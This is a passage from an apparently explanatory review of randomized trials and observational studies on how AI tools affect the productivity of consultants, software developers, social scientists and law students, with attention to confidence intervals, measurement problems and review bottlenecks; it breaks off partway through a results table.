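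Merali measures the gains in earnings per minute, which is the pay for a task divided by the minutes it took. Participants earned $15 for a task with a grade of at least 2 out of 7, and $30 if the grade was 5 or higher. For example, someone who spent 20 minutes on a task and got a 5 earned $1.50 a minute. Comparing people with and without AI, and adjusting for their profession and task, Merali found that AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and by $0.34 on multi-step tasks.

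The second figure has a p-value of 0.46, which implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about $0.60 to a gain of about $1.25 a minute, so the trial does not show whether AI helped with these tasks. The difference between the two types of task is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Participants could use the AI only through a chat window, which was a particular handicap on tasks that needed other programs.

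The dollar amounts depend on the pay scheme and don't measure what an employer would gain. Raising a score from 4 to 5 doubled a participant's pay, while raising it from 5 to 7 added nothing. Averaging earnings per minute also gives a lot of weight to people who finish very quickly. If two people each earn $15, one in 10 minutes and the other in 40, their average time is 25 minutes and their average earnings are $0.94 a minute. If both had taken 25 minutes, they would have averaged $0.60 a minute.

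This helps explain why earnings rose so much although the average time per task hardly changed. People with AI were less than two minutes faster on tasks that took the control group about 27 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Even without the bonus for good grades, their earnings per minute rose by about half.

Merali reports larger percentages, 81% without the bonus and 146% with it. He calculates them from baselines of $0.69 and $0.73 a minute, which come from the adjusted statistical model. The control group actually averaged $0.98 and $1.34, and the unadjusted gains over those averages are 50% and 71%.

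### Why better models did not raise grades

On analytical tasks, AI raised people's average grade from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 7, but better models did not raise it further. When Merali had 11 of the models do the tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Among people who worked with the models, the estimated change was close to zero, and the confidence interval excludes a rise of more than about 0.3 points, so the lack of improvement is unlikely to be just noise.

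People improved on the answers of the weakest models, which scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but people using the strongest models handed in worse work than those models could have written. Merali suggests that people can improve a text slightly better than their own work, but make a much better one worse, bringing it closer to their own level.

If that is right, these participants made the opposite mistake to the consultants in the Kleding case, who followed the model when they would have done better alone. Participants may also have given the models less to work with. In Merali's comparison, each model received the task itself, whereas a participant might have asked for help with one paragraph or left out half of the background. In that case, participants didn't spoil a better answer, because the strong models never gave them one. They could have raised their grades, and often doubled their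 pay, by pasting in the whole task.

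## Software developers

Researchers can measure a developer's output more easily than a consultant's because the work leaves detailed records. Version control software records who changed which line of code and when, colleagues usually approve a change before it goes into the product, and automatic tests check whether it works. Trials have still produced conflicting results on whether AI makes developers faster.

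### One exercise with GitHub Copilot

The 55.8% gain that Sida Peng and colleagues reported in 2023 comes from a single programming task. In 2022, 95 freelance programmers each tried to write a simple JavaScript web server, a program that answers requests from a browser. They could see the automated tests it had to pass. About half, chosen at random, had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that at the time only suggested code.

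Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161. "55.8% faster" therefore means 55.8% less time, or a little over twice the speed. The 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, so the trial shows that Copilot saved time on this exercise but leaves the size of the saving uncertain.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that most software development is very different from this exercise, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers. The programmers also wrote new code, so they didn't have to understand anyone else's, and they were done once the tests passed. A trial at Google by Elise Paradis and colleagues (2024) also used a set exercise and found a smaller time saving, about 21%.

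### Three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) reports three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and a large, unnamed American company each gave a coding assistant to a random subset of its developers. The main outcome was the number of completed tasks, which the researchers measured by counting pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and add to the shared code.

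Developers who used the assistant completed 26.08% more tasks. This is the effect of using the assistant, so the effect of having access to it was smaller. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46% (26.08 ± 1.96 × 10.3), so the data are compatible with both a small gain and a very large one.

The working paper gives separate estimates of 27% for Microsoft, 18% for Accenture and 54% for the third company, with standard errors of 13, 19 and 43 points. Only Microsoft's confidence interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The combined estimate of 26% weights each company's estimate by one divided by the square of its standard error, which gives Microsoft about 64% of the weight, Accenture 30% and the third company 6%. The combined estimate therefore mostly reflects the Microsoft result, and the differences between the companies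 could easily be due to chance.

Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it. New customer support agents also benefited most from their assistant, so this pattern does not seem limited to programming.

Becker and colleagues criticize the study's use of pull requests to measure output, because a developer with an assistant may split the same work into more of them. They also criticize measuring lines of code, which rose 55% in a field experiment by Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), because a program can be longer without doing more. The models in both studies were also weaker than GPT-4.

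### Slower on familiar projects

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had the 16 developers in its 2025 trial describe each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so that nobody could change the measured amount of work by splitting a task up. The researchers then measured how long each task took.

The developers worked on open-source projects that were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code. On average, they had contributed to these projects for five years and made 1,500 changes. They listed real bugs to fix and features to add, broke up anything that would take more than two hours, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task, so each developer was allowed to use AI on some tasks and not on others. METR paid the developers $150 an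 hour.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and an agent that can edit files and run commands. They used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in February and March 2025, when the developers did most of the tasks. A task normally ended once another developer on the project had reviewed the code and the author had made any requested changes.

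Developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. With AI they took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference in average time was larger, at 34%, but the tasks in the AI group also happened to be somewhat harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the developers' own forecasts, using the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

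where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The forecast accounts for much of the difference between short and long tasks, which makes the effect of AI easier to see. Because developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, AI could not have influenced them. The estimated 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.174, since e raised to that power is 1.19.

The interval mainly reflects uncertainty about these developers' tasks. When the researchers also accounted for how results might differ with other developers, the interval widened somewhat. Its lower end was already close to zero, so the evidence that AI slowed this kind of developer is weaker than the evidence that it did not bring the large gains people had expected.

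### Why the tasks took longer

The researchers examined 21 possible causes, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. The comparisons use small samples, so they are suggestive at best.

The developers' knowledge of their projects probably explains a good part of the result. AI slowed them down more on tasks of a type they rated themselves expert in or could do from memory. It helped more when the work was new to them. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when someone saves a change, thought he would have needed another three hours without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialized part of the code, said there was no way the agent could do better than him.

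Some of what the developers knew was not written down. One developer had to keep a line of code because old data depended on it, and explaining such exceptions to the model was hard. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong part of the project. The size of the projects made this worse, and several developers said the AI made changes to unrelated code that they then had to find and undo.

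Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. In the recordings of tasks with AI allowed, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. Together, these would take about 15 minutes of a task that took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it. Developers also spent time writing instructions to the AI and were idle slightly more. They spent less time writing code and looking things up, but this saved less time than the other activities added.

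Developers were free to ignore the tool, but they kept using it even though it slowed them down, probably because they thought it was saving them time. This over-optimism is the fifth cause of the slowdown that the researchers identified.

Unfamiliarity with Cursor does not explain the slowdown, because developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task were still 24% slower with AI. Nor does less accurate self-reporting of working times on tasks with AI, because on tasks with usable recordings the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' reports. The researchers found AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden.

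Developers may also have been slower with AI because they did more on each task. They wrote 47% more code relative to the task's expected length, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and more code is not necessarily more work. Those who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others. The researchers therefore leave open whether extra work contributed to the slowdown.

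These causes also help explain why the results differ from those of the Copilot trial. In that trial, the programmers had no old code to understand and no unwritten rules to follow, and tests showed them immediately whether a suggestion worked. Becker and colleagues write that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects and in unfamiliar code.

### Was it the people or the tools?

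The trial included only sixteen developers, and they were unusual. Few programmers have worked on the same large project for five years, and fewer still work to the standards of a major open-source project. The trial was not designed to estimate the effect on developers in general, and Becker and colleagues state that it doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most of them.

Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown. Almost all the developers had used chatbots, and METR gave them basic training. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others. The developers' results also did not clearly improve during their first 30 to 50 hours with the editor.

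One result initially seemed to support the objection. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that skill with the tool takes a long time to acquire. After the paper came out, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. With his tasks included, the estimated gain for highly experienced users falls to about zero, though two developers are too few to settle the question.

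The stronger objection is that the models are now well over a year old, and better ones might have made fewer mistakes. There was some sign of this at the time, because agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by themselves, although they left out documentation and tests. In its progress report for June to August 2025, METR (2025) adds that an agent's code for a small set of the trial's tasks often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

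Later models have not removed this problem entirely. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, a collection of shorter research updates, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. Accepting the other half is a large improvement on "very rarely", although the tasks were different, but a developer on a demanding project would still have had to check and correct much of the code.

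### Felt speed and measured speed

Developers in the 2025 trial took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. The 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists asked for forecasts predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers estimated task times reasonably well. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which is harder to estimate because nobody does the same task both with and without it.

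Some developers may have mistaken less effort for less time. One told Becker and colleagues that working with AI felt easier, although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, so they presumably benefited from it in some way. A developer might reasonably accept a task taking slightly longer if it was less tiring. But if developers confuse effort with time, an employer who asks them how much time AI saves could get a sincere but wrong answer.

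This is a problem for surveys, which are often the quickest way to collect evidence about a new model. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. Their median estimate was that AI made tasks go three times as fast. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

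Gains in speed can exceed gains in value because people take on extra tasks when AI makes them quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of two days, but would not have built it without AI, and the project may hardly be better for it. METR thinks value is closer to what an employer wants to know, though it is harder for respondents to judge.

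Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. Two of them had public results that METR could check, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or too cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

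The same respondents estimated that in March 2025 AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial was under way at the time, and its participants, a different group, thought AI made them faster when it actually slowed them down. The survey's figures for 2026 are not necessarily as wrong as those participants' impressions, because the tools had improved a great deal by then and the respondents did other kinds of work.

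### Developers who will not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out what newer tools did. By then many open-source developers were using Claude Code and Codex, which are coding agents, meaning tools that carry out a programming task over many steps with little supervision. The trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than before. Ten of its 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report the following estimates, in which a minus sign means that developers took less time with AI:

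| | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimated effect of AI on the returning developers changed from a clear slowdown to a possible speedup. But both intervals from the second trial include zero, so these figures alone do not show that AI saved time.

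METR (2026) considers the data an unreliable guide to the real effect, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they offered. A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour for tasks of their own choosing, and some declined to join. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

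When developers hold back tasks like these, AI looks less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has five tasks. Four take 5 hours each with or without AI, and the fifth takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. Together they take 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first four, they take 20 hours either way, and the trial finds no effect. Random assignment can't correct this because it only covers the tasks that developers submit.

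Developers who refuse to take part at all should bias the estimates in the same direction. Those who expect a lot from AI have the most to lose by working without it, so the trial is missing the people who probably benefit most. METR therefore thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on the true gain. The bias may not be very large, since most developers and tasks seem to have been unaffected, but the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI.

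This argument assumes that developers know roughly where AI helps them. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, because its participants expected AI to save them a lot of time and it slowed them down. If the developers who refused were equally mistaken, losing them would bias the result less than METR supposes. However, a developer who expects a task to take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it would have to be very wrong for AI not to help at all.

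METR also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the hardest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Time also became difficult to measure when a developer started an agent on one task and worked on another while waiting, because it is unclear how many of those minutes belong to the first task.

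METR believes, based on conversations with participants, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It considers the trial itself only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

If METR randomly assigned developers instead of tasks, so that each person worked either entirely with AI or entirely without it, nobody would have a reason to hold back particular tasks. But people who dislike working without AI would be even less willing to join. METR is also considering shorter trials with higher pay, and it has tried methods other than experiments. A study by Amy Deng that METR lists uses 5,305 records of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain.

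### The same task with two models

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a November 2026 pilot in which every participant could use AI. METR gave them all the same task and randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tuned an AI model, meaning that it trained the model further on new data.

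People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because everybody had the same task, participants couldn't withhold tasks that suited AI best. Counting only active human time also removes some of the confusion about how to treat time spent waiting for agents.

The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one adds to a developer working alone. It also covers only one task, which has a clear score: the script's running time. Agents can try many changes and keep whichever makes the script faster, just as the programmers with Copilot could run their tests until everything passed. The difference between the models could be much smaller on a project where the main difficulty is knowing what the maintainers will accept.

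Still, a 1.8-fold difference is large, and both models were considerably newer than those in the 2025 trial. If even part of that difference carries over to ordinary programming, the 19% slowdown is a poor estimate of how current tools affect developers' speed. The trial is still good evidence that experienced developers can misjudge a tool they use every day.

### Learning a new library

Developers in METR's first trial found AI most helpful with tasks they hadn't done before, which are also the tasks they would normally learn from. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how using AI affects that learning. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete short exercises with Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant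 based on GPT-4o that could write the correct code for them.

Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. Those with the assistant had finished the exercises only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some had spent as much as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which helps explain why the group saved so little time.

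Scores seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. Those who left most of the coding or debugging to it generally scored below 40%, whereas those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, scored 65% or more. But only a few people used it in each way, and they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able programmers who would have scored well anyway.

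The gap between the two groups was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program fails. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the exercises and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how Trio behaves. Developers need debugging skills to check code that an AI has written. The quiz came straight after the exercises, so the trial doesn't show whether the difference would last, or whether someone who used the assistant for months would catch up.

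## Whether more code leads to more finished work

A developer who writes code faster doesn't necessarily get more software to customers. The trials in the previous section timed individual developers, but at most companies a colleague then has to approve each change. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage of work that appears in the finished output.

Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check up to 12. With a coding agent, the team writes 15 changes a week, or 50% more. The reviewers can still check only 12, so finished output rises by 20%, and pass-through is 20/50, or 40%. The queue of unreviewed changes grows by three a week. Review is now the bottleneck, so if a better agent raised the team's output to 20 changes a week, the reviewers would still finish 12 and the queue would grow by eight a week.

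Real teams are more flexible, because reviewers are usually developers too and can use the time they save on coding to review more code. But AI can also make review harder. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a case in which AI speeds up the average task but makes a few much slower, and some errors get past reviewers and come back later as extra work. If two of the 12 changes reviewers approve each week come back for repair, the reviewers have time for only 10 new ones, no more than before the team had the agent.

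### Coding agents at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed software work from the first line of code to the finished feature. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company that helps managers track what their engineering teams do, and cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could run a staggered rollout study. They estimate these effects:

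| | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (sets of changes that a developer saves together) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Completed issues | no detectable rise | no detectable rise |

All three coding gains from agents are statistically significant, but for assistants only the rise in commits is. These estimates measure the effect of having access to a tool, so they include developers who never used it.

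An issue is a planned piece of work, such as a bug to fix, which a team records in a program called Jira and closes once the new code is running in the product. Chen and Stratton also counted completed "epics", which are whole projects or features. The estimated effects on issues and epics were positive but small enough to be due to chance. For agents, the data rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. If pull requests really rose by 23%, at most about half of that gain led to finished work, and possibly none did. But the data are also consistent with a rise of 8%, which many firms would welcome.

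Counting issues could miss a gain if teams with AI took on bigger ones. Chen and Stratton checked for this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found that the average predicted time did not change. This method would probably miss work that teams did more thoroughly without planning it differently.

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. This fits a review bottleneck better than some other explanations. A shortage of features to build, for example, wouldn't obviously slow reviews down. The agents' code may also have been worse or harder to understand, since a longer queue delays pull requests but doesn't by itself lead reviewers to make more comments or request more revisions.

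Firms did not clearly change how many people they employed either. Chen and Stratton measured total employment from LinkedIn profiles, and their estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so it is consistent with a 10% cut in engineers.

All of these estimates assume parallel trends. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by arguing that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long a firm's legal approval, security checks and pilot projects take, which probably has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. This is a good argument for comparing a firm that adopted in March with one that adopted in September, but a weaker one for comparisons with firms that never adopted. A firm might also hurry to buy agents because it is about to build a large product, in which case its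 developers would have written more code anyway. Agents only became common in 2025, so most firms had little time to reorganise their work around them.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found much larger gains in coding in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, but these gains were also smaller by the time the product was finished. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. In MIT Sloan's article about the study, *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer mentions reports of developers doing in minutes what used to take a day.

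The study covers 2022 to 2026 and three generations of tools: autocomplete, such as the early GitHub Copilot; agents that work while the developer watches; and agents that finish a task on their own. For developers who had adopted all three, output compared with the level expected without AI was as follows:

| Stage | Output with AI (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
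| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

With each generation of tools, the increase gets smaller at each stage from writing code to releasing software. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Supervised agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Developers chose when to start using AI, and many probably started at the beginning of a busy project. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and was also active on the matching date. They drew these matches from one year earlier because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately. Adopters and their matches had similar trends before adoption, and the researchers ran the same test on coding tools without AI to check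 that the method itself did not produce gains. These checks cannot rule out that people adopt an agent just when they have a lot of code to write.

A 17-fold increase in lines of code is also far larger than the 30% increase in Chen and Stratton's data. Part of the reason is that the first study follows individual users, while Chen and Stratton's follows whole firms, where some developers rarely use the tool. Many public projects also have no reviewer to object to a few thousand extra lines. The percentage gains were larger for less active developers, who started from a low level.

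### How a bottleneck limits the gain

To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with effort at the present one. If output at the previous stage grows by a factor A and effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by the factor

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage's output depends on the work it receives. If θ is 0.5, 1% more code produces about 0.5% more output at the next stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can replace human effort such as reviewing. The closer σ is to zero, the more the stage resembles the review stage in the first example, where reviewers could check only 12 changes however many arrived.

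Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. With θ at 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people still have to do the rest of the work. If σ were 1, doubling the code would raise output by 41%, and output would have no upper limit as code increased.

In this model, a tool's effect on finished work also depends on which stage it helps with. A gain in writing code shrinks as it passes through the later stages, so an equally large gain close to the release has more effect. This may be why output drops so much between pull requests and projects in the table. The most independent agents can produce a complete pull request, but according to Demirer and colleagues, they don't help with the stages after that.

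Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula simplifies by holding human effort constant, although developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. They also estimated σ from the same decline the model is meant to explain, so the good fit doesn't separately show that people are the bottleneck. Some of the decline has simpler explanations. A developer may use the extra pull requests to improve one project instead of starting another, and a team that releases a new version every month will still make 12 releases a year even if each contains twice as much new code.

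Customers can be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications had grown quickly since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more slowly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. In all four marketplaces, total use of new applications in their first three months, as measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase, and a growing share had almost no users. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data can't separate these explanations. This part of the study only compares totals over time, so it also can't show which applications AI helped to build.

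### Merged changes at Microsoft

Developers at Microsoft got more code through review when they used agents. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers there who started using Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI, agents that developers control by typing instructions in a text window, in early January 2026. They counted only pull requests that engineers merged into the shared code, a later stage than writing code or submitting a pull request.

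Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than a statistical model predicted they would have without the tools (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The model uses the output of engineers who never adopted the tools to make this prediction. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but this difference could be due to chance, so the gain did not clearly fade as the novelty wore off. The engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is a gain over older AI tools, not over working without AI.

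The engineers who adopted in the first week were probably among the keenest and may have been about to increase their output anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested for an effect as if the tools had arrived in October 2025 and found none, which makes a long-standing difference between the groups less likely. They also found that the same engineer merged 50% more pull requests in weeks with five or more days of agent use than in weeks without any. But people use a coding tool most in weeks when they have the most coding to do, so this comparison is weaker evidence that the tools caused the increase.

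The company's gain may also be smaller than the 24% difference between the groups. Engineers without agents may have spent more time reviewing the adopters' code, which would have left them less time to write their own. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their questions and interpretation. They found that engineers gained about twice as much in weeks when they used Copilot as in weeks when they used Claude Code, a result that deserves particular caution for the same reason.

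*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company that got around a review bottleneck. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer, and ten months later the company had nearly met it. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with further use. The gains were largest in newer projects and very small in old ones, which is consistent with METR's finding that AI helped least in large, familiar codebases.

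The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months, automatic reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviewers approved changes without comment. The company did not undo or fix merged changes more often, so there was no sign that quality had fallen. But some problems take longer than a few months to appear, such as code that nobody on the team understands well enough to change. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged people to experiment, and the researchers think its gains are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

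### Nineteen days without a newer model

If people are the bottleneck, a better model may add little to finished work. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tested this using a 19-day period when developers lost access to a new model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to it. Most users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80% for Fable 5.

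Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout. Neither group chose the dates, so people switching models when their work changed is unlikely to explain the results. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

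But before Fable 5 came out, the developers who later used it were already merging about 93% of their pull requests within a week, so this share could rise by only about seven points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of the merged ones were merged by the developer who wrote them, and 90% of the sample had no approval from anyone else. For most of this work, merging only means that the developer was satisfied. The result therefore can't show whether a better model helps code get past a demanding reviewer. It also doesn't measure how long the developer worked on each change.

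Counting merged pull requests avoids the ceiling. Hua counted them for six ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models in 2026 and found that developers who switched merged 2.4% more per week than those who did not. The confidence interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a gain of several percent remains possible despite the paper's title. Developers chose whether to switch, so this comparison is weaker than the one around the suspension.

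Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. They did not seem to give the new models harder tasks, judging by the length of the task descriptions and the number of files mentioned in them. This would also explain why Fable 5 made such a difference in METR's pilot, since a better model can help more with a script that people can keep improving for hours than with a routine change that either model could finish.

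### Social scientists with a coding agent

Social scientists write code too, mainly to clean and analyze data. They also have to find a question, obtain the data, interpret the results, write a paper and wait for a journal's reviewers. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomized trial that tested how much an agent's help with coding affects these other stages.

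The trial began in March 2026 with researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, access to Claude Code, and surveyed both this group and the control group over six months. A recruitment notice on Columbia University's economics department website, apparently for the same trial, offered two months of free access and invited researchers from third-year doctoral students to full professors.

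The researchers with Claude Code used AI more than the control group for cleaning data (34% versus 25%), for analysis (42% versus 35%) and for robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under reasonable changes in method (39% versus 28%). After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers.

The extra projects don't seem to have led to extra papers, but six months is too short to tell whether they will. A project begun in April would seldom be a finished paper by October, with or without AI. Faster coding could have helped researchers finish papers already under way, especially those that needed only robustness checks, so the lack of extra papers is still weak evidence of a bottleneck other than coding. The extra projects may turn into papers in a year or two. They may also divide a researcher's attention, or include ideas that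 were worth trying only because coding had become faster.

The groups in the trial also did not differ much in their use of AI. Regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists in the survey rose from 20% to 40% between March and October, so some of the control group probably started using them too. Anyone who did not pay to continue after the two free months lost access for most of the follow-up. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of using an agent throughout.

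Anthropic separately followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own before the study. They produced more research than the other researchers, and an AI grader gave their work higher marks. This could mean that agents help after longer use, but productive researchers may also adopt new tools earlier. The randomized comparison avoids this problem, and it showed no increase in papers.

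Anthropic sells Claude Code and therefore benefits from good results. This is little reason to doubt the finding about papers, which does little to promote the product, but the 14% increase in projects calls for more caution. Participants knew whether they had the tool, and if they reported the number of projects themselves, those who had it might have been more willing to count a quick analysis as a new project, whereas papers are harder to miscount.

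Even if researchers eventually finish more papers, journals may not be able to review them all. Anthropic warned of this when it published the trial's baseline survey of 1,260 social scientists, saying that the tools could worsen congestion in the scholarly record. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But these respondents had signed up for the tool, and developers in METR's first trial were also confident about a gain that did not appear.

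AI can also help at a later stage of research, when a draft already exists. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial from 2024 with 31,020 papers that researchers had posted online. For about half of the papers, the researchers received comments from a language model by email. Over the next month they posted 12.55% more revised versions than the others, but revisions were so rare that this was only one extra for every 200 papers. Many of the researchers may never have opened the comments, and the number of revisions does not show whether the papers got better.

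## Lawyers

Lawyers' writing ranges from simple contracts that follow a familiar pattern to client memos that may depend on exactly why a judge ruled a certain way. In several trials, the same people did different legal tasks, so the results show how much the effect of AI can vary within one profession.

### Four assignments with GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had 59 students at the University of Minnesota Law School do four assignments of the kind law firms give to new lawyers:

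- a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, for a fictional client
- a two-page contract between a homeowner and a house painter
- a page for an employee handbook about breaks for pumping breast milk, for which students had to find the law themselves
- a memo advising a client whether a product containing an allergen needed a warning label, using four court cases supplied with the assignment

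Half of the students, chosen at random, used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other half used it for the handbook and the memo. Everyone first watched about two hours of training videos. The students worked remotely, recorded their own time and earned a flat fee. The researchers told them to stop once they would feel comfortable handing the work to a supervisor, and graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4.

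| Assignment | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved (95% interval) | Change in grade, 4-point scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 | 122 | 24% (8% to 40%) | +0.17 (−0.03 to +0.37) |
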